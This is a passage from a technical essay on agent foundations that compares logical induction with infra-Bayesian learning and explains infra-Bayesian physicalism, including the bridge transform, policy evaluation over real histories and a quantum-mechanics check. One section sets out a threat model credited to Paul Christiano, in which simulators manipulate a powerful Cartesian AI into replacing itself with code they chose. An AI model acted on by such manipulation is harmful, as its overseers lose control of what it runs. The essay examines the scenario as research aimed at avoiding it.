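for every computable distribution μ, where w(μ) is its weight in the mixture. The first inequality is the paper's theorem that a logical inductor dominates the universal semimeasure, and the second is the ordinary mixture bound. If μ is the truth, forecasts from P∞ therefore lose at most a fixed number of bits more than forecasts from μ. The reverse domination fails, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of all consistent ways of completing arithmetic, and M gives it none. But P∞ is itself uncomputable, and the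 daily prices only approach it.

### No hypothesis has to be true

Only that last guarantee, which is useful mainly when a computable distribution generates the observations, resembles having a prior that contains the truth. A trader doesn't need a model of the world. It can trade on a single fact, such as that the slow program never outputs 3, and make no trades on other sentences. The existence theorem doesn't require any trader to use even one such fact. If no efficient trader can detect a pattern, the market's prices may not reflect it either, but the criterion still holds.

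The complaint that logical induction assumes realizability therefore fails as stated. The market's prices also all converge, whereas a misspecified Bayesian's beliefs may not. The learner that considered only two coins kept swinging between them with ever greater confidence. The price of a sentence can't swing forever between 40 and 60 cents, because a trader that bought low and sold high would make 20 cents each time.

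This also helps with embeddedness. The argument against exact self-models assumed that an agent must simulate a world that includes its own computation. A logical inductor can price a sentence about a computation, including its own, without running that computation. *Logical Induction* shows that if the price of a sentence on day n lies clearly between two bounds, the price of the claim that it lies between them approaches $1. The inductor's estimates of its own current prices therefore become accurate, at least for sequences of sentences that a program can write down quickly.

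The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent and that the facts arrive from a computable source. The second assumption rules out axioms chosen by tossing coins. The paper says that one can build a version with access to random bits, but doesn't include it. The computability assumption is the closest the paper comes to an assumption about the world. The market mechanism doesn't seem to depend on it, and Kosoy soon published a version without it.

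### Markets for partial hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism has roots in logical induction. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy 2017) generalizes the methods of logical induction from sentences to sequences of observations, which may be random. Its "incomplete models" are what infra-Bayesians now call partial hypotheses. The paper replaces logical induction's traders with gamblers who bet against a forecaster, which sets its forecasts so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit.

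Suppose that, under a partial hypothesis, the chance that the next bit is 1 always lies between 0.3 and 0.45, but the forecaster puts it at 0.6. A gambler can sell a $1 bet on 1 for 60 cents. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler pays out at most 45 cents on average, for an expected profit of at least 15 cents. By a standard theorem of geometry, a bet of this type exists for any forecast outside a convex set. The gambler can't keep winning forever, so the forecasts must move towards the set. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of partial hypotheses, some forecaster converges with probability 1 to every true hypothesis on the list.

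Kosoy's forecaster covers some cases that the results about Solomonoff's prior left out. If every second bit copies the one before it, the forecaster learns to predict a fixed number of steps ahead that the two bits in a pair will match. It can also learn probabilistic patterns, such as that each of three possible readings always has a probability of at least 10%. That hypothesis covers any process seen through a sensor that shows a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. The true distribution can also depend on the forecasts.

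Convergence in Kosoy's theorem is weaker than in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because it covers only a limited stretch of the future, whose length the designer chooses in advance. Kosoy's theorem also guarantees nothing unless at least one partial hypothesis on the list is true, so Kosoy calls the setting "partially realizable". *Logical Induction* makes no such assumption about its market, but the market cannot learn a pattern that no trader can detect, just as Kosoy's forecaster cannot learn a partial hypothesis that is missing from its list.

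### Guarantees without a deadline

The logical induction criterion doesn't depend on a market's prices over any finite number of days. A logical inductor would still satisfy it if someone set every price to zero on the 23rd day. Knowing that a market satisfies the criterion is therefore no reason to trust today's prices.

No program can compute, for each sentence, a day on which the price will be within 10 cents of its limit. The limit is $1 for a theorem and $0 for a sentence that the axioms refute, so a program that could find such a day could separate theorems from refutable sentences by checking whether the price was above 50 cents that day. No program can separate them for Peano arithmetic.

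A critic of the paper objected that this makes the criterion too weak to identify good algorithms. If the market stopped admitting traders after some astronomically large number of them, no one would live long enough to observe a difference, yet the theorems would no longer follow. Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic, and that the paper's achievement is to prove that such a reasoner can exist, not to supply a practical algorithm. Blackwell and Dubins gave no rate of convergence either. A market that stopped admitting traders would still learn every pattern whose trader was already in it.

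Kosoy also pointed to a stronger property that follows from the construction, a limit on each gambler's total winnings that is inversely proportional to its weight, like the (1 + L)/w above. A gambler with weight 2⁻²⁰ could win on the order of a million dollars. This limit is closer than it looks to the 20 bits that a Bayesian loses when the truth has the same weight, because a gambler that reinvests its winnings can turn one dollar into a million by doubling its money 20 times.

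Neither limit determines when the mistakes will happen. No market could meet the same deadline for every trader, because a trader may have a hard mathematical fact built into its code. If the market prices that fact at one cent, the trader can multiply its money by 100, no matter how late this happens. Kosoy's defence seems right about what the theorem achieves, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide whether to rely on a price next week. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

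Part of the original objection still applies because the market, like the learners in Kosoy's argument, needs more computation than any of its traders. Each day it must run every trader it has admitted and search by brute force for suitable prices. Restricting it to faster traders reduces the computation, but it then learns fewer patterns. An embedded inductor could therefore learn only those regularities in its world that are detectable by programs that use far less computation than it does.

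That limit is real, but it differs from the problem caused by a false realizability assumption. A Bayesian without a true hypothesis loses the guarantee that its forecasts will become accurate, whereas a logical inductor in a complicated world keeps its guarantee, which applied only to traders weaker than itself. Computational efficiency doesn't favour infra-Bayesianism, since Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for episodes isn't efficient either.

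### From prices to actions

Infra-Bayesians' main complaint is that logical induction has no interesting guarantees for an agent that acts. Its theorems are about the prices it assigns to sentences, whereas infra-Bayesian regret bounds are about the reward an agent earns.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, suggests using a logical inductor's prices as probabilities in a prisoner's dilemma between programs, where one program may have to predict whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before it can find a proof either way. But a 90% probability that the other program will cooperate doesn't determine what the first should do, because that depends on how likely the other is to cooperate if the first cooperates, and how likely if the first defects.

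One can try to calculate such conditional probabilities from market prices by dividing the price of "I take the mountain road and arrive on time" by the price of "I take the mountain road". If the agent never takes that road, both sentences are false and both prices fall towards zero, but their ratio can be almost anything. No trader can make much from a wrong ratio, because the shares end up worthless whatever the road is like. The market therefore doesn't solve the problem of the driver who knows only the coast road.

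Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that their inductor is not a decision-making algorithm, since it doesn't even choose which questions to think about. They also say it is unclear whether a logical inductor has good beliefs about impossible situations. An agent with a deterministic program faces such situations whenever it considers an action that its program will not choose.

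Abram Demski takes up the problem in his 2021 essay *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. An agent that forced itself to try every action now and then would eventually press a button that destroyed the world, if it had one. Demski would prefer an agent that experiments only when it expects the information to be worth the risk. He suggests that a learning theorem for such an agent would probably have to assume an environment without traps, good feedback about utility, and no payoffs that depend on predictions of the agent's choice. These assumptions appear among his open questions about a decision theory that he goes on to reject for other reasons. Infra-Bayesian theorems also exclude traps, but they can allow for predictors.

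As a test case, Demski proposes rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who can predict the agent's decision perfectly but can't predict an extra source of randomness. The agent chooses among a finite number of mixtures. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, an opponent who plays to win each round holds the agent to these averages:

| Agent's mixture | Opponent's best reply | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|
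| Always rock | Paper | −1 |
| Rock or paper, half each | Paper | −1/2 |
| All three equally | Any move | 0 |

Against such an opponent, the agent only has to find the best of a few fixed options. A cleverer opponent might let rock win until the market priced it highly, and then start beating it. Demski sketches a possible proof that this wouldn't work in the long run. The argument uses a trader who bets that no option will do better in the long run than mixing all three equally. If the trader loses money, the opponent has been losing points to the agent. If the trader makes money, prices come to reflect its bet and the agent settles on the equal mixture. Either way, the agent eventually does at least as well as if it had always mixed equally.

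The sketch assumes that the agent learns the value of the equal mixture, which it can do only by continuing to play it. The infra-Bayesian version is simpler, because a hypothesis that lets the opponent answer each mixture with any move has a worst-case value of 0, and the maximin rule picks the equal mixture immediately. Kosoy notes that if there are finitely many hypotheses and each round starts afresh, a standard bandit algorithm can learn by treating the hypotheses as its arms. By Demski's own test, infra-Bayesianism has a method with a guarantee, while logical induction has only a plausible sketch. But the guarantee is modest, because an agent whose only hypothesis allows any reply from the opponent still averages 0 against one that always plays rock, although it could win every round with paper.

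### One winner or every true pattern

Demski thinks logical induction has an advantage over infra-Bayesian learning because it learns many patterns at once. In the essay, he writes that a logical inductor learns every partial model that applies, meaning that it violates each one only finitely often. He calls infra-Bayesian learning a "one-winner type system" because only the most useful partial model ends up with a probability of 1.

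For example, suppose every even bit of a sequence is 0 and every odd bit is 1. In a market, one trader can bet on the even bits and another on the odd bits, and together they force the prices to reflect both patterns. But an infra-Bayesian agent that holds the two patterns as separate hypotheses gets a better guarantee only if its prior also contains their intersection.

But this limitation comes from the guarantee about reward, not from partial hypotheses as such. Kosoy's 2017 forecaster converges to every true hypothesis on its list, however many there are. In 2021, neither theory had a general way to combine several partial patterns into a reward guarantee better than the best one that any of them offers separately.

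In a discussion with Demski the same year, Kosoy questioned the criterion itself, asking why an agent should care that traders could exploit its beliefs if its environment and goals make such trades impossible. In Kosoy's view, good beliefs matter because they lead to good actions, so the standards for belief should come from the standards for action. Demski agreed that this was a weakness of the idea. He still thought betting arguments had strong support because they imply so many properties that seem desirable for other reasons, and he said that a formal connection to more practical criteria would be great.

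I think Kosoy's question is the most damaging point in the exchange. The criterion requires the market to price remote digits of π accurately even if nothing will ever depend on them, but it hardly constrains the prices for outcomes of actions the agent has never taken. An agent would usually care more about those outcomes than about the digits. The theorems about beliefs remain true and useful, but they don't show that an agent with those beliefs will do well.

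Demski's best example on the other side is an agent whose only goal is for someone to press a certain button eventually. The agent can always wait another day, and no finite delay proves that it has failed. Suppose it chooses the action that gives the highest conditional price to "the button gets pressed eventually". Conditional on pressing today, this price approaches $1. If the agent never pressed the button, the axioms could not refute "nobody ever presses it", and a theorem of logical induction says that the limiting price of an unrefuted sentence is above zero. The price conditional on waiting would therefore stay below $1 by some margin, and pressing would eventually look better. Demski offers this argument without a proof. Kosoy wanted a rigorous theorem and was sceptical of goals that refer to an unlimited future in this way.

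Kosoy said that a theory with all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and a more general class of goals would be convincing, but that logical induction was not such a theory. Demski agreed about logical induction and said he expected a broader theory to contain both logical induction and infra-Bayesianism. He suggested a market with separate prices for buying and selling. There, a belief that the chance of rain is between 30% and 45% would mean buying a bet on rain at 30 cents and selling it at 45.

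Appel and Kosoy's 2025 algorithm is a step towards a combined theory, because it uses a market's forecasts to bound regret. Kosoy had asked why exploitability matters, and in this setting, at least, it matters because the bettors' profits measure errors that could reduce the agent's reward. But the algorithm forecasts only what the agent will observe, and does not price mathematical statements.

### Computations as evidence

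Kosoy's answer to mathematical uncertainty is "Turing reinforcement learning", which works much like the "metacognitive" agents of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. As one of its actions, the agent can choose a program to run, and it then observes the output. It doesn't need a separate theory of logical uncertainty, because it learns about mathematics the same way it learns about everything else.

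Demski doubted that this captured everything logical induction offers. A logical inductor's prices can change with more computation, even without new observations, and Demski thinks rational people also change their minds just by thinking for longer. For example, someone may sleep on a question and wake up with a firmer view, without being able to name anything they learned overnight.

Kosoy replied that the agent does have evidence in such cases, but that it comes from computation. Suppose an engineer thinks a bridge has a 20% chance of failing in a storm, runs a simulation, and lowers the estimate to 2%. This is an ordinary update on the simulation's output, though it looks unexplained if we track only the engineer's beliefs about the bridge.

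Demski accepted that one can describe a change of mind as an update on hidden evidence. But he still wanted a general account of which changes are rational that doesn't require identifying the evidence, and the logical induction criterion is such an account. He also asked whether the infra-Bayesian approach could represent every reasoner he had in mind by treating it as a program and adopting the partial hypothesis "trust what this program outputs". Kosoy was fairly sure that it could. Demski pointed out that watching a program reason may take far more computation than reasoning the same way. Kosoy agreed that an agent whose hypotheses were all opaque programs would learn slowly and very inefficiently, and suggested using such programs as components of hypotheses that also have some explicit structure.

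An agent of this type has Knightian uncertainty about both the world and the results of computations, and Kosoy describes the two as entangled. Events in the world often depend on the outputs of programs, including the agent itself, even though those outputs may depend on nothing physical.

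## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: hypotheses without a boundary around the agent

An agent that uses Turing reinforcement learning is still Cartesian, even if it has credal sets instead of single distributions. Kosoy and Appel therefore count their own earlier theory among the Cartesian ones. They developed infra-Bayesian physicalism because they think stating hypotheses in terms of one agent's inputs and outputs causes problems even for a learner that doesn't need a true hypothesis.

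### The price of a bridge rule

A Cartesian learner needs a bridge rule, which translates physical states into pixel values, to predict what its camera will show. Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* that the theories of physics are simple and elegant but this translation is "something monstrous". The bridge rule is probably longer than the laws of physics.

A simplicity prior makes sense because the world seems to follow simple laws, but most of the hypothesis this learner needs is the bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel add that, before seeing any data, such a learner finds it about as plausible that it is a random clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because the two bridge rules are about equally long.

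Kosoy and Appel argue that even if a bridge rule takes few bits, learning it can set an agent back far more than it would a pure predictor. If the rule takes 1,000 bits, the mixture bound adds at most 1,000 bits to a Solomonoff learner's total log loss over its whole life, which is very little for a machine that receives millions of pixels a second. But suppose an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right password of n binary digits. The password adds n bits to the description of the game, but finding it takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ attempts on average, or half a million when n is 20. There are also more hypotheses at longer lengths, and testing them all takes computation.

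The password is an extreme case, though. A failed attempt rules out one password, whereas a wrong bridge rule usually gets most of the picture wrong at once, so a robot should be able to tell fairly soon that it isn't dust. Kosoy and Appel have a better answer, which is that the hypotheses that pass these easy tests agree about nearly everything. The data that would separate them therefore arrive slowly, and some of the hypotheses may go wrong only in rare situations where a mistake does serious harm.

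Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, so that every pixel goes black. No physicist would take seriously the theory that ordinary physics holds until this moment and that the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, then changes. But for a Cartesian learner, this theory is only slightly more complex than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description of an observation. If the exception adds 15 bits, the theory starts with 1/32,768 of the weight of ordinary physics. This ratio stays the same until the camera first goes black, because the two theories make the same predictions up to then. The weight is small, but the learner gives a similar weight to a theory of this kind for every other simple observation it hasn't yet made.

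Cartesian agents also can't reason about their own origins. Evolution helps explain why we exist, which counts in its favour, and we can then use the theory to predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A Cartesian agent could still learn about resistance from hospital records, but it takes its own existence for granted, so it can't treat that existence as something a good theory should explain.

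Kosoy credits the remaining problem to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and admits that it seems absurd at first, but finds it more convincing with further thought. In this scenario, intelligent beings in a universe with fairly simple laws want to influence ours and work out that someone here is building a powerful Cartesian AI. They simulate everything the AI observes and write the results somewhere that is easy to describe in their physics, such as a row of electron spins. The AI can now explain its data either by our physics with a long bridge rule for a camera or by their physics with a short bridge rule for the spins. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter overall, it starts with 2¹⁰⁰ times as much weight.

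The simulators can keep their predictions accurate until a moment they choose. They then set up the simulation so that something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with code they have picked, and something terrible happens if it doesn't. The AI learns that this prediction was false only after it has replaced itself. This works only if the AI reasons about the simulators' motives in some detail, so only very capable agents are at risk.

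### Programs and physical states

Kosoy and Appel instead describe the universe from nobody's point of view and have the agent search the description for its own program. If the universe runs that program on a certain input, the agent can expect to observe that input. To make this precise, they must define what it means for a universe to run a program.

They start with a finite set R of programs, each with an output from a finite alphabet Σ. A computational universe is a function y that assigns an output to every program in R, and the set of all such functions is

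Γ = Σᴿ

With two programs that each output 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one of them is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs may not know which. Programs that never stop have no correct output, but the functions in Γ still assign them an output. This is harmless because no evidence can contradict it.

Each hypothesis also has its own set Φ of physical states, where a state is a complete history of the universe. One hypothesis might describe these histories in terms of tennis balls and another in terms of quantum fields. The core of the hypothesis is a joint partial belief Θ about Γ × Φ, which covers both how computations turn out and what the physical world is like. Beliefs about the two usually depend on each other. If a calculator is multiplying two numbers too large for you to multiply in your head, you are unsure what the product is and which digits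 will appear, but you expect the digits to match the product.

Θ is a slightly generalized credal set. Its members are "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. At least one member must be a full distribution, and whenever Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. The theory uses losses instead of rewards, so the worst case is the highest expected loss, and missing weight counts as zero loss.

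### The bridge transform

In the interview with Filan, Kosoy explains the main idea using counterfactuals. Suppose a program can output 0 or 1. If the physical world would look different depending on the output, the universe is running the program. Otherwise, nothing shows that the program is running.

The bridge transform formalizes this. It starts from beliefs about pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x a physical state, and produces beliefs about triples (y, α, x), where α is the set of computational universes that the physical world does not rule out. If a program has the same output in every member of α, the universe runs that program, and Kosoy and Appel call the computation physically realized. Marcus Ogren's 2025 exposition, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If the answer is 16 in one member of α and 42 in another, then nothing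 physical can depend on it, so nobody has ever worked it out mentally or on a working calculator, or laid out 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid.

The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), contains every contribution θ over such triples that meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. Take any function s from Γ to Γ. In every triple, replace y with s(y) and keep α and x as they were. Discard the weight of any triple in which s(y) is not in α. Then ignore α and add up the weight on each pair of outputs and physical state. The result must belong to Θ.

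The first condition means that the physical world never rules out the truth about computations. The second lets you change the outputs of programs in any way consistent with the facts that the physical world determines. If Θ doesn't allow the changed outputs together with the same physical state, then α was too large, and the physical world determined more than α implied.

### One program, two outputs

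For a single program that outputs 0 or 1, Γ is {0, 1} and α is {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The universe runs the program exactly when α has one member. In this example, the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output.

Suppose first that a lamp displays the output, with green for 0 and red for 1. Θ then contains every contribution that puts weight only on (0, green) and (1, red). The triple (0, {0, 1}, green) would mean that the program is unrealized while the lamp is green. Let s swap the two outputs. The triple becomes (1, {0, 1}, green), and the procedure keeps its weight because 1 belongs to α. But no contribution in Θ puts weight on (1, green), so the triple fails the test. The triple (0, {0}, green) passes, because after the swap the output 1 is outside α and the procedure discards its weight. The universe therefore runs the program.

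Now suppose the lamp is green whatever the output. Swapping the outputs in (0, {0, 1}, green) gives output 1 with a green lamp, which Θ now allows, so the program need not be running. But (0, {0}, green) still passes, for the same reason as before, so the program might be running. In this theory, an agent can be sure that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel defend this by arguing that any description may leave out detail. For example, someone who opened the lamp might find a component that depends on the output. The same asymmetry leads to the monotonicity principle, which limits what a physicalist agent can want.

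A noisy lamp falls in between:

| | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Probability if the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability if the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Let s send both outputs to 0. Every triple in which α is {0, 1} survives this, so the total weight on "unrealized and green" can be at most 0.8, the probability of green when the output is 0. If s sends both outputs to 1 instead, the limit is 0.3. Both limits apply, so the smaller one decides. For red it is 0.2, and the probability that the program is unrealized is therefore at most

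0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism Proofs Part I* shows that this maximum is always 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. Here the distance is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so the maximum is also 0.5. For example, the lamp could display the output half the time and otherwise light up at random, independently of the program, with a 60% chance of green. Green then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the output is 0 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if the output is 1, as in the table.

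With more than one program, the physical world can determine how the outputs are related without determining any of them. If the lamp is green when two programs give the same output and red when they differ, a green lamp allows α to be {00, 11}.

Randomness can also hide a computation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the lamp shows the output or its opposite, and no trace of the toss remains. Green and red are then equally likely for either output, so the distance is 0 and the program need not be running. If the physical state includes a record of the toss, the output can be determined from the lamp and the record together, so the universe runs the program. Averaging hypotheses could likewise hide computations that can be detected under each hypothesis alone, so an agent with several hypotheses applies the bridge transform to each one separately before it averages them.

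The transform has other desirable properties. Applying it again, with the sets α in the role of physical states, gives no new information. Adding detail to a physical description doesn't change which programs run if the detail depends on computations only through what the description already contained. Kosoy and Appel say that such properties are most of the justification for the definition, which they did not derive from the intuition it expresses. Nobody has proved that it is the only definition with these properties, and Ogren lists such a proof as future work.

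### Why ordinary probability fails

Kosoy argues that this theory needs Knightian uncertainty because, with Bayesian hypotheses, the transform implies that "more or less, all programs are always running". This follows from the second condition. If the agent in the example of the always-green lamp is certain that the output is 0, Θ puts weight only on (0, green). If α were {0, 1}, then sending all outputs to 1 would produce (1, green), which Θ excludes. So α must be {0}, and the universe counts as running the program although nothing in it depends on the output. In Kosoy's example, the universe always counts as running 2 + 2.

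Ordinary uncertainty doesn't help. Suppose a Bayesian gives probability 1/2 to each output, with the lamp green either way. Let θ be a member of the bridge transform, and let a, b and w be the total weights it gives to {0}, {1} and {0, 1} as values of α. Sending all outputs to 0 leaves a weight of a + w on (0, green), and sending them all to 1 leaves b + w on (1, green). The Bayesian's distribution gives each of these pairs only 1/2, so

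a + w ≤ 1/2 and b + w ≤ 1/2

and adding the two gives a + b + 2w ≤ 1. If the weights of θ add up to 1, then a + b + w = 1, and w must be zero. The universe runs the program again. The argument extends to any number of programs, because the corresponding sum counts the weight of each α once for every member α has. When the weights add up to 1, every α can have only one member, so the physical world settles every output. Only contributions with some weight missing escape this, which may be why Kosoy says "more or less".

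Under Knightian uncertainty, the two limits are 1 instead of 1/2, because Θ contains one distribution that assigns probability 1 to output 0 and another that assigns probability 1 to output 1. So w can be as high as 1.

One might object that this makes it subjective which programs the universe runs, since the answer changes with what the agent knows about mathematics. Kosoy and Appel discuss this problem without fully resolving it. They point out that the agent is part of the universe, so when it learns a mathematical fact, its memory holds a physical trace of that fact. Anyone who knows that the agent has learned the fact should agree that the universe contains this information. Kosoy and Appel would like to turn this into a theorem about agreement between physicalist agents.

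### How an agent finds itself

An agent's source code is a program G that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. R includes the computation of G on each history. The agent can obtain its own code as a quine does, so it can look for these computations in any hypothesis.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers what G might do after seeing a red room, such as raising the left hand or the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs G with a red room as input. This is what it means for the hypothesis to predict that observation, so the hypothesis doesn't need to specify where the camera is.

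This changes each of the problems with Cartesian learners. A hypothesis in which physics changes when the camera goes black now has to specify that event in physical terms, or in terms of the computation in which G sees black. Kosoy and Appel estimate that this takes about as many bits as the agent's whole source code, instead of about 15. A simulation hypothesis no longer gains from a shorter bridge rule. The simulators can still try to deceive the agent, but they lose the factor of 2¹⁰⁰, and Kosoy and Appel hope that an agent could then protect itself by acting only where its plausible hypotheses agree.

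A hypothesis can also be right or wrong about whether the agent exists. Under a hypothesis in which the universe never runs G, every policy has the same loss, so that hypothesis doesn't affect the agent's choice. A hypothesis that makes the agent's existence likely has more influence, as a theory like evolution should. A hypothesis in which the universe runs G on every possible history usually has little influence too, because everything then happens whatever the agent does.

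In this theory, the number of identical copies doesn't matter, and two copies count separately only if their histories differ. The universe either runs G on a given history or doesn't, though it may do so with a probability between 0 and 1. Kosoy doubts that the number of copies means anything, and asks how many copies of an AI there are if two servers run the same program in different rooms or the same room, or if one server computes every byte twice to guard against errors.

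It is less clear how much complexity the theory saves. Filan asked whether someone has to specify which physical situations count as running which programs. Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a broad prior over possible connections between computations and physics and narrows it down with evidence. But each connection is part of some hypothesis and adds to its length. The laws of physics determine what the atoms in a computer do without referring to G, so a hypothesis must still state how those atoms are connected to G's output. If that takes many bits, it brings back part of the complexity of the bridge rule. Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined a simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses, so no one could calculate the difference in complexity.

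### Real memories and false ones

To choose a policy π, the agent considers what would happen if G followed π. In the simplest version, it keeps only the members of the bridge transform that put all their weight on computational universes where G's output matches π on every history, and takes the highest expected loss among them.

This step also needs Knightian uncertainty. If a Bayesian is certain that they will raise their left hand, the only contribution consistent with raising the right has no weight, so raising the right has an expected loss of zero. Any action the agent is certain not to take would therefore look optimal, and an action with a probability of 1/10 would have its loss divided by ten. A physicalist agent avoids this by having complete Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour, so for every policy its beliefs include a full distribution in which it follows that policy.

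The simplest version has a different flaw, which is that it makes the agent responsible for copies with false memories. Suppose someone runs G on an invented history in which the agent spent years in a laboratory. If what that copy does counts as a consequence of the policy, then the agent can never rely on its memories when it acts, and an agent that can't rely on its memories can't learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore require G to follow π only on real histories. A history is real if it meets two conditions:

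- For every earlier stage of the history, the universe runs G on that stage, and G's output there is the action that the history records.
- Any results in the history that came from the agent's computer are correct.

If the agent remembers raising its left hand in a red room and then entering a green one, the memory is real only if the universe ran G in the red room and G raised the left hand. Dreamless sleep doesn't affect this, because it adds nothing to the sequence of actions and observations. But if someone starts G with a memory of raising the right hand, the policy doesn't cover what that copy does, and the agent treats the copy's behaviour as an outside event.

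With C(π) for the set of pairs (y, α) that satisfy this restricted requirement, the loss of a policy is

L(π) = max E_θ[L(y, α)]

where the maximum is over the members θ of the bridge transform that put all their weight on C(π). The agent picks the policy with the lowest value. Because it does this once, for all histories, it avoids the conflicts with its future selves that Demski and Garrabrant expect of agents that give up Bayesian updating.

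Kosoy and Appel call their definition of real histories tentative. The one result they had in its favour was that C(π) depends only on what π does on histories that could arise under π.

### Caring about computations

The loss L(y, α) depends only on the outputs of programs and on which programs the universe runs. It isn't defined on the physical state x, which would be the natural choice, because each hypothesis has its own kind of physical state. An agent that wants paperclips would need a translation from quantum fields to paperclips, and that is another bridge rule. It would bring back a version of the towel problem, since "the fine-structure constant doubles in value if all the paperclips are red" would again be an exception that is simple to specify.

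A selfish agent cares about its own program, G. It might want the universe to run G on a history in which it takes a pleasant bath. Kosoy and Appel define the loss for such an agent by starting with an ordinary loss for complete histories. They assign each partial history on which the universe actually runs G the loss of its worst possible continuation, then take the lowest of these losses.

Other agents care about programs that are not their own. One of Kosoy and Appel's examples is an agent that wants gliders, which are moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a simple rule for how a grid of cells changes from step to step. The agent wants the universe to run that rule from starting positions that produce gliders. An agent that wants diamonds needs a theory of physics in which it can define a diamond, though the theory doesn't have to be true. It wants the universe to run the computations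 that simulate a world with many diamonds according to that theory. Kosoy and Appel did not know how to extend this approach to theories that involve chance.

An agent can therefore care about things it never observes, such as the suffering of someone far away, which is difficult to express when losses depend on observations. Because every physicalist agent's loss is a function of the same kind of pair, we can also define exactly what it means for two agents to want the same thing. Ogren considers this essential for even stating the problem of aligning an AI with a person, since Cartesian agents with different sensors have losses over different sets.

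The theory commits the agent to valuing a simulated diamond as much as a real one, which many people would reject. Filan asked about two worlds, a quantum one that contains a simulation of a classical universe and a classical one that contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist loss can't differ between them. Someone who wants chairs in a classical world and sofas in a quantum one can't express that preference in this theory. Kosoy thinks this may also be liberating, because it no longer matters whether we live in a simulation.

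### Recovering the Cartesian case

A theory without a boundary around the agent should still give the usual answers when there is one, and Kosoy and Appel prove that it does under certain conditions. Their translation takes any Cartesian hypothesis, including an infra-Bayesian one, and uses the agent's complete histories as the physical states. The only programs are those that compute what G does on each history, so an element of Γ is a policy.

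For example, suppose an agent finds itself in a red room with probability 0.7 or a green room with probability 0.3, and then presses button 0 or 1. The right button is 1 in the red room and 0 in the green room, and pressing the wrong one loses 1 point. Γ contains four policies, each written as the button pressed in red followed by the button pressed in green, so 10 means pressing 1 in red and 0 in green. If the agent sees red and presses 1, its behavior is compatible with policies 10 and 11, so α can be as large as {10, 11}. These policies agree about the red room but not the green one, so the universe need only run G in the red room, where the agent is.

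Now evaluate the policy 11, which always presses button 1. In the worst case, the universe runs G only in the room that occurs. With probability 0.7 the agent is in the red room and loses nothing, and with probability 0.3 it is in the green room and loses a point, so the expected loss is

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

as in an ordinary calculation. The bridge transform also allows smaller sets α, in which the universe runs G in both rooms. But the selfish loss then takes the better of the two histories and comes to zero, so these are never the worst case.

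Kosoy and Appel prove that the two losses agree in general for a selfish agent if the environment responds only to actions the agent really takes. They extend the theorem to agents with a computer, provided the other programs it can run aren't entangled with the agent's own behaviour. The losses can differ if the environment contains a predictor that simulates the agent. In counterfactual mugging, for example, Omega may have to run the agent on "heads" when the coin has landed tails. A selfish Cartesian agent cares only about the branch it is in, but for a selfish physicalist the simulated agent's experience of heads is real, and its loss counts. Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact and expect it to be avoidable for agents that aren't selfish. However, it does seem to follow from the theory, which draws no distinction between a thing and a simulation of that thing.

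Quantum mechanics is a harder check, because physicists disagree about how its mathematics relates to what an observer sees. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* builds a physicalist hypothesis from the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results. The hypothesis assigns every measurable quantity its Born-rule probabilities and places no constraints on the correlations between quantities. The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent the universe runs and what those copies observe. The main theorem shows that the results are statistically consistent with the Copenhagen interpretation, the usual textbook account, in which each measurement has a single result that occurs with its Born-rule probability.

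Before the analysis was finished, Kosoy told Filan that there would be only one universe and normally one copy of the agent. The finished analysis was closer to the many-worlds interpretation, since copies that have seen different results can coexist. Unlike in the usual many-worlds picture, the universe runs only some of the branches, and the theory gives probabilities for which ones. This is a serious test because the hypothesis contains no observer and no rule for collapsing a wave function, so the theory could easily have failed to reproduce the standard predictions. Kosoy calls the result a milestone and has since renamed the theory "Formal Computational Realism".

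### Could an ordinary learner discover physicalism?

The translation also works in the other direction. For a selfish agent, physicalism amounts to a Cartesian framework with an unusual prior. Since a learner with Solomonoff's prior never does much worse than any computable alternative, AIXI might seem to do about as well as a physicalist agent once it has enough data.

Kosoy and Appel reply that one can't write down the physicalist prior without the agent's source code, because the prior's predictions depend on where the universe runs that code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite source code, so the prior isn't on its list of hypotheses. An agent with finite code can give the prior some weight, but that weight may be tiny. Suppose we measure an agent's intelligence by how rarely a random policy does at least as well, so that a score of n means a chance of 2⁻ⁿ. If the random draw favors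 short programs, an agent with a program of K bits is drawn about once in 2ᴷ tries, so its score can't be much higher than K. A highly intelligent agent therefore has a long program. A hypothesis that has to include the whole program starts with a correspondingly low weight, and the agent needs a lot of data to learn it.

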